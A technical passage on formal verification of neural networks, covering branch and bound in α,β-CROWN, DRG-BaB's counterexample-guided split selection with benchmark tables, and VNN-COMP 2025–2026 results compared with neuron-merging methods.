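The output peaks at 1, at x = −1 and again at x = 1. Suppose the query is whether y can exceed 1.5. R(x + 2) is always active and equals x + 2. The upper line for R(x) joins the two ends of its range, which gives R(x) ≤ (x + 2)/2. The other two neurons have negative outgoing weights, so an upper bound on y needs lower lines for them. A lower line can have any slope from 0 to 1, and α,β-CROWN adjusts these slopes to tighten the bound. The best choice here is a slope of 1 for R(x + 1) and 0 for R(x − 1), so

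y ≤ (x + 2) − 2(x + 1) + (x + 2) = 2.

This doesn't prove the property, so the verifier splits on R(x):

- If R(x) is active, x lies between 0 and 2 and y = x − 2R(x − 1). A lower line with slope 1/2 gives y ≤ x − (x − 1) = 1.
- If R(x) is inactive, x lies between −2 and 0 and y = x + 2 − 2R(x + 1). A slope of 1/2 gives y ≤ x + 2 − (x + 1) = 1.

Both bounds are below 1.5, so one split settles the query.

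Like the merging methods, branch and bound starts with an over-approximation and refines it when a proof fails. But each subproblem uses the same network with fewer allowed inputs, so finished subproblems don't need to be revisited and bounds computed earlier remain valid. The subproblems also have the same structure, so a GPU can process them in parallel. CEGAR-NN changes the network in every round, so residual reasoning needs special conditions before it can reuse earlier results.

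### Using spurious counterexamples to choose splits

The number of subproblems depends heavily on which neurons the verifier splits. Many rules give priority to neurons with wide ranges or use estimates of how much each split would improve the bound on average. DRG-BaB, a version of α,β-CROWN by Li and colleagues, instead uses spurious counterexamples, as CEGAR-NN does.

The counterexample requires no search. When a proof fails, the verifier already has a linear bound on the output, and it sets each input to whichever end of its range makes that bound worst. If the original network satisfies the property at this input, the counterexample is spurious, and each undecided neuron gets the score

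|A| · (upper line − actual ReLU output),

where A is the neuron's coefficient in the bound and the bracket is the error at the counterexample. The score is 0 if the bound uses the neuron's lower line, because the verifier can reduce that error by adjusting the slope. The upper line is fixed, so only a split can remove its error.

In the DRG-BaB example, two neurons have equal coefficients. The sum entering neuron A lies between −2 and 18, and the sum entering B lies between −4 and 4. At the counterexample, these sums are 8 and 0. The upper line for A gives 9 when the true output is 8, and the upper line for B gives 2 when the true output is 0. DRG-BaB splits on B because its error is twice as large, even though A's range is more than twice as wide. The coefficient also accounts for how much the neuron affects the output, which the refinement scores in CEGAR-NN and NARv leave out.

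However, always choosing the ends of the input ranges can hide errors. In the one-input network above, the counterexample is always x = −2 or x = 2. Every upper line meets its ReLU there, so all the scores are 0. All-zero scores are unlikely in an image classifier, where each neuron depends on many inputs.

Li and colleagues compared DRG-BaB with BaBSR, a standard rule that estimates the improvement from each split, and with FSB, which tries out candidate splits before choosing one. Each cell gives the average number of branches, followed by the average time in seconds:

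| Network | BaBSR | DRG-BaB | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 1,699 (9.80) | 8 (7.07) | 6 (10.27) |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 33,533 (25.18) | 52,884 (30.90) | 19,768 (19.61) |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 63,474 (40.66) | 48,757 (29.37) | 34,936 (26.11) |
| MNIST ConvBig | 911 (8.53) | 996 (9.64) | 651 (8.40) |

DRG-BaB had a lower average time than BaBSR on two of the four networks. A few hard queries dominate the averages, since the median was at most 52 branches for every rule. On CIFAR-10 Wide, DRG-BaB was at least as fast as BaBSR on 93% of queries but had a higher average time because it was much slower on a few.

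To test how much the counterexample contributes, Li and colleagues measured the errors at the centre of the input region instead. The average number of branches rose from 8 to 11 on CIFAR-10 Deep and from 52,884 to 79,847 on CIFAR-10 Wide. Replacing the coefficient A with the gradient of the original network raised the average on CIFAR-10 Deep far more, from 8 to over 310,000. The counterexample helps to locate the error, but most of the benefit on CIFAR-10 Deep comes from correctly measuring how each neuron affects the bound.

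### Results from VNN-COMP

VNN-COMP compares many more tools than either merging study. The organisers run every tool on hardware of equal cost. Several organisers develop competing tools, but they publish the benchmarks and results. A tool earns 10 points for each correct answer and loses 150 for each wrong one. The organisers then scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100.

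α,β-CROWN led in both 2025 and 2026. In 2025, it scored 1,600 on the 16 regular benchmarks in one of the two scorings that Kaulen and colleagues report, so no tool beat it on any of them. NeuralSAT followed with 1,360 and PyRAT with 1,219.

The 2026 contest had 13 tools and 24 regular benchmarks. Ladner and colleagues report these leading results:

| Tool | Score (maximum 2,400) | Queries solved (of 3,373) |
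|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | 2,279 | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | 1,814 | 2,679 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,726 | 2,637 |

Vibecheck was new in 2026. A two-person team at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. It combines several existing techniques with a branch-and-bound solver that runs on a GPU. In both years, the organisers concluded that the best tools combine bound propagation on GPUs with branch and bound.

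The networks in the 2026 contest ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties on the largest, an image classifier called VGGNet16. The largest network in the two merging studies, the six-layer MNIST classifier, has about 532,000 parameters.

But the number of parameters alone does not determine how hard a query is. Some of the VGGNet16 queries allow changes to only one pixel, which leaves most neurons with a fixed state. α,β-CROWN solved only 152 of 180 queries on much smaller networks with seven layers of 250 neurons, where the time limit averaged 30 seconds. It solved only 38 of 60 queries in a benchmark designed to include hard robustness properties.

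ACAS Xu, the main benchmark for the merging methods, no longer distinguishes between the leading verifiers. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each solved all 186 queries, and SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal verifier, solved 92 without case splits. Merging neurons can save little time on such easy queries.

None of the tool descriptions from either year mentions merging neurons. CORA came fourth in 2025 and sixth in 2026. Although the CORA toolbox includes Ladner and Althoff's merging method, the team describes its entries as using zonotopes (geometric sets that enclose the possible values) and splitting. Marabou, Planet and Verinet, the backends in most of the merging experiments, entered neither contest.

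The absence of merging tools doesn't show that they would have done badly, because many of the benchmarks are outside their scope. Only six of the 24 regular benchmarks in 2026 consist entirely of fully connected ReLU networks. Liu and colleagues note that convolutional networks can be rewritten in this form, but they have not tested NARv on convolutional networks.

The networks with seven layers of 250 neurons would be a good test for ARVerifier. They are fully connected ReLU networks, similar in size to the six-layer MNIST classifier on which ARVerifier helped α,β-CROWN solve more queries, and α,β-CROWN left 28 of the 180 queries unsolved. But ARVerifier's overhead could cancel out its gains under the competition's short time limit.
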